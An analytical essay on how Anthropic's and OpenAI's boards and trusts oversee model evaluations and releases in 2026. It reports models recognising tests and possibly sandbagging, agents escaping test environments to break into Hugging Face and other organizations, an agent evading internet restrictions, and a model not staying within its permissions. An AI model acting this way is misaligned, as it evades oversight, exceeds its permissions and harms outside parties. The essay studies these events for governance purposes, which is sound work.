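Anthropic's directors may also have to review two models at once. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on September 28, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. If the directors had received each model's results two weeks before its release, they would have had both sets to read for eight days. Anthropic told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier, so this will keep happening. Two models from the same family may share many of their tests, which would make the second report quicker to read, but a tired director could assume that the findings about the first model also apply to the second.

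### When a model recognises the test

More staff and time would not solve every problem, because a test of a model's behaviour is only informative if the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. Researchers have found that more capable models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour. A made-up company with only a few emails, or a password left in an unlikely place, could reveal to a model that it is being tested.

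Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that models' possible awareness of its tests creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", Hindustan Times reported. Anthropic also warned that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities during training that nobody may notice until after release.

OpenAI's trap for Astra shows why evaluation results are hard for a board to judge. Astra scored zero, meaning it never fell for the trap, unlike its predecessor. It may have been better at staying within its limits or, as the more capable model, better at spotting a trap. Either would produce the same score, so a director who reads only the score can't tell which explanation is right.

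An expert would ask whether the model's written reasoning mentioned a test, and whether its behaviour changed when the testers made the scenario more realistic. A finding of no misbehaviour would deserve little weight if the model often wrote that it suspected a test. It would be somewhat reassuring if the model never wrote this, but a model can recognise a test without saying so. Testers can keep removing clues that the scenario is a test, but a better model may notice subtler ones. Even a board of experts therefore could not treat a good test result as proof that the model will behave well elsewhere.

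The same weakness affects capability tests. A model that recognises that it is being tested could deliberately do badly on a dangerous task, and its developer would then underestimate what it can do.

### How hard did the testers try?

A low score is also reassuring only if the testers tried to draw out the model's best performance. Testers call this elicitation. The model's measured ability depends on the tools they give it, how they phrase the task and how many attempts they allow. These details are among the first to be cut when someone condenses a long report into a page for the board.

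Suppose that a developer gives a model 100 hacking tasks, allows one attempt at each, and the model completes five. The board reads that the model has a success rate of 5%, far below the 50% at which the company would start to worry. (All these numbers are invented.) A real attacker does not have to stop after one attempt, and can usually tell whether an attack has worked. If the model has a 5% chance of success on every attempt at every task, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is

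1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

The attacker could expect to complete about 92 of the 100 tasks, and the model would be well over the company's line.

But the same 5% could have a harmless explanation. Perhaps the model always completes the same five easy tasks and can't do the other 95 at all. Fifty attempts at each task would then produce the same five successes as one attempt. Real models are likely to fall somewhere between these extremes, and a 5% success rate is consistent with any of these cases.

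Kolter or Christiano would know to ask how many attempts the testers allowed and how the results varied from task to task, but they couldn't work out the answers from the summary. If the testers allowed only one attempt, nobody at the company would know how the model does with more. Running the extra attempts takes 5,000 trials instead of 100, and computing power is expensive. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work during a sample week in July 2026, and its prospectus gives no figure for safety spending. A board that wants better tests may therefore have to argue for more of the company's computing power as well as more time.

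Members without a technical background can still ask the testers, "What would an attacker with a month and a large budget do that you didn't?" They will find it harder to tell a good answer from an evasive one.

### Does the Trust need to understand the tests?

In a list of takeaways from the prospectus, thezvi calls the Trust a governance body and not an AI safety body, but gives no argument there. Other critics have pointed to the trustees' lack of technical expertise in AI. They grant that the trustees are thoughtful and would care about sharing AI's benefits widely, but say that this is different from being able to judge whether Anthropic is making good decisions about safety.

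The reply is that the trustees' job is to choose good directors, not to read test logs. Anthropic's description of the Trust supports this, since a spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the Trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. Choosing directors requires judging their character and independence, which a former judge or central banker may well do better than an alignment researcher. Bernanke also led the Federal Reserve, which supervises banks even though they know more about their own risks than it does.

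If this is the trustees' task, the directors they choose should be able to question the tests. Shah said the Trust chose Hastings for his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to addressing AI's challenges for society, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Daniela Amodei praised Narasimhan's record of bringing new medicines to patients in a heavily regulated industry. These are good reasons to put someone on a board, and Narasimhan is used to making decisions from trial results. But drug companies also have to submit their trial data to a regulator, whose scientists can disagree with them, and no such regulator checks the reports on Claude that Narasimhan reads.

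The reply has also become weaker since February 2026. In 2023 it was reasonable to describe the trustees' job as electing directors. They must now also approve any decision to go ahead that depends heavily on what competitors are doing, and since April they have had to approve the outside reviewers of a Risk Report. To use these powers well, they have to judge whether Anthropic's estimate of the risk is sound and recognise a good evaluator.

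The trustees could address much of this criticism by filling two vacancies. The Trust was one short of its intended five members when Bernanke joined, and one of its seats on Anthropic's board was still empty in October. Appointing an experienced AI evaluator to either position would again give Anthropic an overseer who, like Christiano, could challenge a test report on technical grounds without also working for the company.

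## Has OpenAI's committee ever delayed or changed a release?

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), testified in the Musk trial on May 12, 2026 that the committee had formally requested a release delay twice. The public record doesn't identify the models. His testimony came before OpenAI's hardest decisions of 2026, which concerned the Hugging Face breach and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI announced several pauses and delays that summer and autumn, and described them as the company's own decisions.

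### The o1 review

The first model that OpenAI publicly said the committee had reviewed was o1, which reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024. Four days later, when it announced the SSC would become independent, it said the committee had reviewed the results of o1's safety evaluations and the criteria for judging whether the model was fit to launch. The full board had also reviewed the safety assessment.

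Committee members who see only the results have to accept management's standard for a pass, so it is useful for them to see the criteria too. OpenAI had rated the preview "medium" for overall risk, and a member who knew the criteria could see that this was the highest rating at which the company's rules then allowed a release.

OpenAI didn't say when the committee carried out the review or what it concluded. Sam Altman was probably still a member at the time, since OpenAI described the review in the past tense and the committee's independence in the future tense. The o1 case is therefore good evidence that the committee received evaluation findings, but weak evidence that it acted as an independent check on the chief executive.

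### What Kolter has said about delays

Kolter was more guarded before the trial. In an interview published on November 2, 2025, he told the Associated Press that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever had to halt a release or require changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential.

Six months later he said under oath that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model, and that management had not pushed back.

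Kolter's answer is the best evidence of a documented action by the SSC. He took part in the events, and OpenAI's records could expose a false answer. He has an interest in presenting his committee as effective, and the answer suited OpenAI, which was defending itself against the charge that it had betrayed its mission. But neither is a strong reason to think he invented the two requests.

Kolter did not say which findings worried the committee or how long the delays lasted. "Sort of formally" could mean a recorded vote or a firm email from the chair. It is also unclear whether the requests changed anything, because managers who didn't object may already have been considering a delay. OpenAI released at least ten models between September 2024 and Kolter's testimony, so formal requests were uncommon.

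Informal delays may be just as important. A part-time director can ask for more data without accusing anyone of recklessness, and if the launch waits for the answer, the request has the same effect as a temporary halt. Kolter's account suggests that OpenAI at least sometimes waits for the committee's final review. Some of these delays, though, may have happened because management's first report was incomplete.

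As of November 2025, the public record contained no sign that the committee had ever delayed a model. That record was misleading if either formal request came before then, though both could have come in the following six months. In any case, OpenAI does not routinely announce the committee's interventions, so outsiders can't conclude from an ordinary launch announcement that the committee did nothing.

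Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, testified on the same day as Kolter. Asked whether the non-profit had staff for AI safety research, he said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the non-profit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research, so this doesn't contradict Kolter, but the description is still odd because the non-profit's committee can halt the PBC's releases.

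### The open-weight model

One candidate for Kolter's two requests is the open-weight model OpenAI was preparing in 2025. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computers. In June 2025 Altman postponed it, saying that OpenAI's researchers had achieved something unexpected and needed more time. In July he postponed it again, this time for further safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He wrote on X that OpenAI could not take the weights back after releasing them.

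OpenAI released the model in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5, 2025. Before the release, it retrained the larger version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, since attackers could do the same after downloading it. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) concluded that even the retrained version did not reach the High threshold in either field.

The July postponement fits Kolter's description well. It happened in the right period, the stated reason was safety, and a committee would have good reason to ask for more tests before an irreversible release. But Altman announced it as the company's decision and did not mention the SSC. Managers could have made the same decision for the same reasons, so the postponement is not a documented case of the committee acting.

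### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment during a cyber evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had no release to delay, because the more capable of the two models involved was a research prototype that it never meant to release. But the SSC's authority covers development as well as launches, and OpenAI mentioned the committee more often in this case than in any other that year.

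OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' part in the breach on July 21. On the same page, it said that the committee was overseeing its review of the incident and getting regular briefings on new restrictions on its research systems and their impact. The restrictions were slowing research. In a July 28 update, OpenAI added that it would go over the completed review with the SSC and the SAG.

OpenAI was vaguer in its August 26 technical report on the breach. It wrote that the investigation and fixes had "been subject to review through OpenAI's established safety governance processes" and described the general roles of the SAG and the SSC. It did not attribute any conclusion or instruction to the committee, or say whether the final review promised in July had taken place.

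The committee was therefore informed after the breach and had some part in overseeing the response. Its role before the breach is unknown. A warning could have helped on at least two occasions. On June 27, staff responding to suspicious activity advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, and the agents broke into Hugging Face that weekend.

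A board committee can't review every server crash, and the staff who handled these events did not understand how serious they were. But a safety committee should hear about a pattern of escapes, and one employee later admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", according to Not For Private Gain. In the technical report, OpenAI also promised to clarify who could pause activity after such an incident and who could approve restarting it. This suggests that even staff had been unsure who was responsible for these decisions, and they may not have known when to involve the committee.

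### The August training pauses

Right after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research systems if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

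OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gave the breach and early evidence about Astra's cyber abilities as the main reasons. The company said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not mention the SSC.

Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had always said it would act if its models' capabilities were outpacing its work on safety and alignment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this as a sign that Astra was showing misalignment. Two weeks later OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Altman's post and OpenAI's claim could both be true if earlier versions of Astra behaved worse or if Altman had other models in mind. Outsiders can't tell exactly which evaluation finding led to the pause, so they don't know which one the committee needed to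 see.

The SSC probably knew about at least the first of these measures, the immediate halt to risky runs, because OpenAI had said in July that it was briefing the committee on restrictions that slowed research. It is less clear whether those briefings covered the two-week training pause, and whether they came before or after management's decisions.

Either the committee or OpenAI's managers could have decided on the pauses. The committee's members have to put the mission before profit in safety decisions, while managers would have been reluctant to give a rival a lead. Axios noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Anthropic had insisted only days earlier that its own safeguards were good enough for it to carry on. But OpenAI's managers had just learned that their agents had broken into another company, and a second breach could have harmed OpenAI far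 more than losing two weeks of training.

OpenAI also told its staff to stop suspicious activity without waiting for senior approval. If the monitoring system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Part-time directors can't decide that quickly, so the SSC's useful role would be to approve the rule and check that staff follow it.

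### GPT-6 Astra

The decisions on Astra began on the night of August 6, when OpenAI concluded from expert assessments and several days of internal tests that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities. The company told Axios first, according to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026), and published the finding on August 7.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the company's next steps. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and increased testing of the safeguards. It also planned to have government agencies and AI safety organizations test the model. OpenAI did not mention the committee here either.

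Less than a day passed between the conclusion and the announcement. The committee's members could have held an emergency call, and the briefings on the breach may have prepared them for the news. But if managers acted first and told the committee afterwards, that was reasonable, because they didn't need permission to pause their own work and waiting for a meeting would have left the risky activity running.

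OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. On September 1 it designated Astra Critical, and Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, explained the decision to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In *Path to Astra*, published that day, OpenAI said the safeguards were good enough for release. The rollout began on September 3.

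OpenAI changed the release as well as delaying it. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. Defenders would get wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The company also added a monitor that can stop a task if the model seems to be doing something unauthorized, and accepted that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. The SSC has the power to require measures like these, but OpenAI didn't say who proposed them.

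Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the forbidden requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, and the company was relying on other safeguards to catch many of those. Before the launch, a committee member could have asked how often a request got past all of the safeguards, since an attacker has to defeat the whole system and not just the model's refusals. To use an invented figure, if the other safeguards missed one in ten of the requests that the model let through, about 0.85% of all the forbidden requests would succeed. A member might accept that rate for an occasional user but not for an attacker who could try thousands of times.

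The SSC most likely reviewed Astra before September 3. OpenAI had promised in 2024 to brief it on the safety evaluations of major releases, and Kolter had described a final review. Management is unlikely to have skipped that step for the company's first Critical model, only weeks after the breach. But this is an inference from the usual procedure, and it doesn't show what the committee asked for or whether it received it.

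### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

By September 25, three weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI had announced another pause, covering nearly all training, evaluation and other use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to September 20, when an agent in training got around internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

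OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. That statement doesn't specify who must be confident. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, managers could decide to resume and leave it to the committee to object.

On September 28, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. This is the clearest case in 2026 of an evaluation finding stopping a planned launch altogether. Management may have been willing to shelve the model without much pressure, since another agent had broken its restrictions a week earlier. The committee could also have insisted, but no public evidence shows that it did.

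The table separates what OpenAI or its managers decided from what a reliable source attributes to the committee.

| Date | Evaluation finding or event | Management's decision | Who made it public | Documented action by the SSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Safety results for o1, with a "medium" risk rating | Release a preview | OpenAI | Reviewed the results and the launch criteria; conclusion unknown |
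| July 2025 | Need for more safety tests of the open-weight model | Postpone the release | Altman | None known |
| Before May 12, 2026 | Unknown | Did not resist two requests for delay | Kolter, in court | Formally requested a delay twice |
| July 2026 | Agents' breach of Hugging Face | Investigate and restrict research systems | OpenAI | Oversaw the investigation; decisions unknown |
| August 7, 2026 | Astra possibly Critical in cybersecurity | Pause Astra work that fell short of new security rules | OpenAI | None known |
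| August 18, 2026 (announced) | The breach and early results for Astra | Pause some training for two weeks and hold back the largest run | OpenAI and Altman | None known |
| August 28, 2026 | New safety requirements in place | Restart the largest run | OpenAI | None known |
| September 1–3, 2026 | Astra Critical, safeguards judged good enough | Release it with limited access to cyber abilities | OpenAI | None known |
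| By September 25, 2026 | Agents' evasion of internet restrictions | Pause most work with tools on the most capable models | OpenAI | None known |
| September 28, 2026 (reported) | GPT-6.1 Astra not reliably within its limits | Shelve the October release | The Wall Street Journal | None known |

### Three explanations for OpenAI's silence

"None known" could mean that management never asked the committee, that the committee agreed with management, or that the committee intervened in private. OpenAI's announcements could read the same in all three cases, because a company normally presents a decision as its own, regardless of who first argued for it.

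Management may not have asked the committee about some of the pauses. The published rules entitle the SSC to a briefing on major releases, but not to a say in every interruption to training. This is most plausible for August 7, when OpenAI acted overnight, and least plausible for Astra's launch. OpenAI also mentioned the SSC repeatedly in July, when it wanted to reassure people about its investigation, so it might have done so again in August if the committee had played a leading part.

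That argument has limited force, however. OpenAI announced that the committee was overseeing an investigation, but the two delays that Kolter described became public through a lawsuit. The company may be more comfortable saying that its directors are watching than that they overruled its managers. Better evidence that management didn't ask would be a dated email or minutes showing that the committee first heard of a decision after managers had carried it out.

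The committee may have had nothing to announce because its members read the test results, asked a few questions and found management's plan sensible. This seems the most likely explanation for Astra's release, given the promised briefing and the weeks OpenAI spent on safeguards. Minutes recording the committee's support before the launch would confirm it, especially if they showed that members had the full reports and time to read them. An approval given an hour after a slide presentation would be much weaker evidence.

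The committee can also have considerable influence on a release it approves without objection. Managers who expect Kolter to object to a weak safeguard may strengthen it before they go to him. Drafts or staff testimony might show this if they recorded managers discussing what the committee would accept.

Kolter's testimony describes private intervention by the committee, so it can't be ruled out in the later cases. The committee might have asked for the limits on Astra's cyber abilities, or refused to let GPT-6.1 go out in October. To establish this, an investigator would need to see management's plan from before the committee reviewed it. The committee would deserve much of the credit if managers had proposed an August launch for Astra with full cyber access and the plan changed after an SSC meeting, but little if the plan already included the delay and the limits.

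The explanation may also differ between decisions. Management could have paused Astra work on August 7 without asking the committee, told it the following week, and then accepted its conditions for the September launch.

The best place to look for the committee's influence is in OpenAI's decisions to resume work after a pause. Management took the cautious step of pausing several times after scares, without visible pressure from the directors. Oversight is most useful when managers want to start again. They decided to resume the cyber evaluations on July 7, the large training run on August 28 and Astra's release on September 3. The decision to resume the cyber evaluations turned out badly, and OpenAI has not said whether the committee knew about it.

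OpenAI could answer much of this question without revealing anything dangerous. Its agreements with the two attorneys general require the PBC to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. Not For Private Gain asked the company to use the first report to explain when the SSC had used its powers and how it had learned of the incidents before the breach. A list of dates would show whether the committee heard about each decision before or after management made it. To tell whether the committee changed a decision, readers would also need to know what management had wanted to do.

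## Have Anthropic's board or trust ever acted on a finding?

Anthropic's board has approved changes to the company's safety policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has elected directors, but neither action is the same as holding back a model because of a test result. At OpenAI, by contrast, Kolter testified under oath that the committee twice asked for a delay. The evidence on Anthropic comes mostly from policies and company announcements, which show fairly well what the directors and trustees should have received but much less about what they did in response.

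### The lapses of the first year

When Anthropic introduced version 2.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in October 2024, it also reviewed its first year under the old version and admitted to four lapses. One was the weak elicitation in some evaluations. Anthropic listed three others:

- It finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with different ones, without updating the policy.
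- In one field, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy called for, which was meant to leave room for a sixfold increase in scale before a model reached a threshold.

The extra three days hardly mattered, and Anthropic said its teams had used them to get better performance out of the model. The missing margin was more serious because, without it, nobody could say how much warning the tests would give. Anthropic relied instead on observation and rough predictions, and judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk.

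The change to the autonomy tasks is the most directly relevant to the board. Anthropic conceded that its old policy was ambiguous and could be read as requiring a policy update, which would have needed the board's approval. Staff may therefore have bypassed the board, although the company believes they did so to run a better test.

In its disclosure, Anthropic didn't say whether anyone told the board or the Trust about the lapses when they happened. The directors very probably knew by October 2024, because they had to approve version 2.0, which rewrote the rules in question. It extended the three-month interval to six months, stopped prescribing the tests in advance and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. Anthropic had a reasonable case for the changes, since the short interval had pushed teams to test often rather than well. But a board that hears about a broken rule and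 a proposal to relax it at the same time should ask whether it would have relaxed the rule if no one had broken it.

In February 2026, Anthropic released an internal policy that made it easier for staff to report such lapses, adding reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports, so directors can learn of a lapse before the company proposes a new rule.

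### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied its ASL-3 protections. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that in internal tests the model had been more effective than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic had not established that the model needed ASL-3, but it couldn't clearly rule out the risk and called the step "precautionary and provisional". The protections included classifiers that watch for weapons-related content, better detection of jailbreaks and stronger security against theft of the model.

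The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made this decision under version 2.2 of the RSP, which entitled the board and the Trust to see the evidence before launch but didn't require their consent. Management had also chosen the cautious option, so a director could have helped most by asking whether the protections worked.

The board was poorly placed to press the question. Anthropic's website listed only four directors at the time, according to Obsolete. They were very probably Dario and Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi and Jay Kreps, since Reed Hastings did not join until the end of that month. If so, half the board was the chief executive who had made the decision and his sister, the company's president.

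The board did affect these protections once, by approving version 2.2. It took effect on May 14, days before the launch, and narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, while the previous one had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal one.

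That argument is plausible for weapons made by amateurs. But the timing is awkward, because the directors reduced the requirement just before it was first due to apply. Anthropic's changelog doesn't record whether they had seen the biology results for Opus 4 when they agreed to the change.

### The promise to define the next level

In its first RSP, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, the next set of protections, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete pointed out that the company had since released an ASL-3 model without doing so.

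An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After publication, the company added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the next level, and that the new policy didn't include them.

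Anthropic's changelog largely settles the factual dispute. In the entry for March 31, 2025, the company wrote that it had decided not to keep its commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance, because thresholds don't naturally fall into discrete levels and the rule would add unnecessary complexity. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its protections. Anthropic therefore dropped the original promise less than two months before the first launch it would have applied to. It did so in a public document, but its website's summary of that version mentioned only the new promise.

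Obsolete also asked what a commitment was worth if the company could go back on it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson disputed that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, citing the rule that the board approves changes in consultation with the Trust. That rule makes the two bodies responsible for holding the company to its commitments. The board must have agreed to this change, and the trustees should at least have heard about it. Because of the change, when Anthropic said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4, directors had a broad threshold to compare the model with, but no tests that the company had committed to before it saw the results.

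### How the board came to approve version 3.0

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for a second danger, that its models could automate much of its AI research. It said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a Sabotage Risk Report on the model, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5. Anthropic presented both the determination and the report as the company's own.

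Two weeks later, Anthropic published version 3.0 of the RSP, which dropped the commitment to hold back a model, whatever competitors did, until adequate safeguards were ready. Evaluation findings were part of the reason. The announcement described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

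Anthropic's other reasons were that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the protections needed at higher levels. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that security against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

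The directors had to approve this change, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't give their votes or the trustees' advice. If the directors elected by the Trust voted against the change, or the trustees advised against it, the board overrode the people appointed to resist commercial pressure. If everyone agreed after seeing the biology results, the change would look more like a considered judgement by the overseers. "Consultation" could mean anything from months of discussion to a call the day before the vote.

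Kaplan defended the change to TIME, saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post. The post accepts this logic and finds it more worrying than bad faith, because even a sincere promise was dropped once it became a disadvantage. It also compares the policy with the company's valuation, without claiming that one caused the other. Anthropic was valued at about $4 billion when it made the commitment and $380 billion when it dropped it, twelve days after closing a $30 billion funding round.

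The post goes too far in calling the old commitment the last one that bound the company. Anthropic still promises to delay when it has a clear lead, or when every competitor with a model that could automate AI research can make a strong safety case that Anthropic can't yet match. Version 3.1 also made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. But directors can't enforce a freedom to pause, and both promises depend on what competitors are doing.

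The approval of version 3.0 is the best evidence that Anthropic's board has acted on evaluation findings. Management based its case for the change partly on test results, and the policy could not change without the directors' approval. However, the new version gave management more freedom to release models when the results are unclear, which is the opposite of what people usually mean when they ask whether a board acted on a warning. It may still have been the right decision if the old rule was unworkable, as Anthropic argued.

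Two months later the Trust gained the right to be briefed, to request reviews and to approve reviewers. The trustees may have won these rights by asking for them during the consultation, but Anthropic's log doesn't record who proposed them.

### Restricted and suspended models

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to selected partners because the model could find and exploit security flaws. In a reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei later wrote that the company had had models of this class since February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. In the meantime, it offered them to a limited group for defensive work. He thought Anthropic had probably given up much of a lead of several months.

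This costly decision was based on a finding about the model's abilities, and it had some effect. In its *Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic (2026) counted more than 33,000 serious flaws that defenders had found with Claude in widely used software, though it did not credit them all to Mythos.

In his account of the delay, Amodei describes what "we" did and doesn't mention the board or the Trust. He was replying to a critic who doubted the company's willingness to make sacrifices, so he had little reason to describe who had argued for what. He is also a director, and the board could have backed the delay, or insisted on it, without his saying so. Thezvi accepts that the items on Amodei's list were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic's decision in several cases.

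Claude Fable 5 launched in June and was later suspended. The suspension would count as a documented board action only if the directors made the decision. Managers could also have withdrawn the model on their own or because a government ordered them to, and a government order would be evidence of outside pressure.

The rules on reporting had changed a good deal between Opus 4 and these launches:

| Decision | RSP version in force | What management owed the board and the Trust |
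|---|---|---|
| Launch of Opus 4, May 2025 | 2.2 | Its decision, the full report and feedback, before the launch |
| Launch of Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.2 | The same |
| Mythos Preview for selected partners, April 2026 | 3.1 | The next Risk Report, after approving it |
| General release of Mythos-class models, June 2026 | 3.3 | The next Risk Report, after approving it, and regular briefings for the Trust |

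The right to see evidence in advance was therefore weaker for the more dangerous models. But managers may have told the directors much more than the policy required, particularly about a model they considered too risky for general release.

### The July breaches

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured cyber evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. By September the count had risen to four. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

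Managers could order those pauses without anyone's consent. The directors had the harder task of testing the explanation for the breaches. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence that the models had misaligned goals. According to Calvin's list of complaints, it later backed away from the letter, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. A board that relied on management's first explanation would have relied on one that the company did not stand by.

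The RSP may not have guaranteed that the directors heard promptly about the badly configured test. The board has a right to prompt notice of serious breaches of the policy, and a badly configured test isn't necessarily one. The Trust's briefings have to cover capability tests, so the trustees had a stronger claim to hear about it, though only at the next briefing.

Anthropic engaged METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, for an eight-week investigation of the four incidents. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile commentary, criticized the choice because people at METR and Anthropic have personal connections and a shared background in effective altruism. The Trust's right to refuse a reviewer is meant for such concerns, but it covers reviews of Risk Reports and may not extend to investigations of incidents.

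### Has the Trust used its review powers?

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, but the dates and terms of those reviews make it doubtful that the Trust requested them. Anthropic was already running pilot reviews in February 2026, two months before the Trust could request one.

The first of METR's two published reviews of the August 2026 Risk Report covered misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their work as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

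That veto doesn't fit the RSP's procedures for external review, which apply to any review the Trust requests and let reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential. Either management arranged this review voluntarily on its own terms, or the company departed from its procedures. The first explanation is more likely, so the review is weak evidence that the Trust used its power to request one. The trustees could also have requested a review that was never made public.

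The second review came out on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low. But it thought the models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold by then.

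Overseers ought to hear about this sort of disagreement. An outsider's doubt doesn't trigger the RSP's mandatory review, but the Trust can ask for one. The trustees could have used METR's conclusion to question management at a briefing or to ask for a second opinion on the threshold.

Anthropic's board and trust would have had little time to act on METR's review before the next launch. METR published the review on November 5, 113 days after the date it assessed. Anthropic's *Announcements* show that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 came out on November 9, and that the company began presenting its share offering to investors the next day. The trustees may have seen METR's conclusions in draft. If they first read them on publication, a request for another review could hardly have produced an answer before the launch, and delaying the launch would have disrupted the offering.

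If the Trust had refused a reviewer, evidence of it would be hard to find, because management would probably propose somebody else and the public would see only the reviewer who was accepted. If Anthropic engaged METR under the RSP after April 29, the trustees must have approved it. But the company could also have treated METR's work as a pilot that didn't need their approval.

Management seems to have initiated the much deeper access that METR received in October, judging by Anthropic's account. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the arrangement to a commitment made the previous month in Amodei's essay on pacing AI development, and to the White House accord the company had signed. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems,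 and can publish their assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. METR thus has much more freedom to publish than it had a few weeks earlier.

### Approval of Risk Reports

The Trust can withhold approval of a Risk Report only when management has to ask for it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes management as having to ask when a decision rests "partly" on marginal risk, but the current text requires this only when marginal risk plays a "major role". On GovAI's reading, management would have to ask much more often, so the absence of any published vote would be more surprising.

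The Trust probably had nothing to approve on automated research in the August report, because Anthropic considered the risk low in itself. It did not need to argue that competitors would impose the same risk anyway. Anthropic is more likely to make that argument about biology, since it had already said that it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. It might still justify its biology decisions by its safeguards and the models' benefits, in which case the two executives could decide alone.

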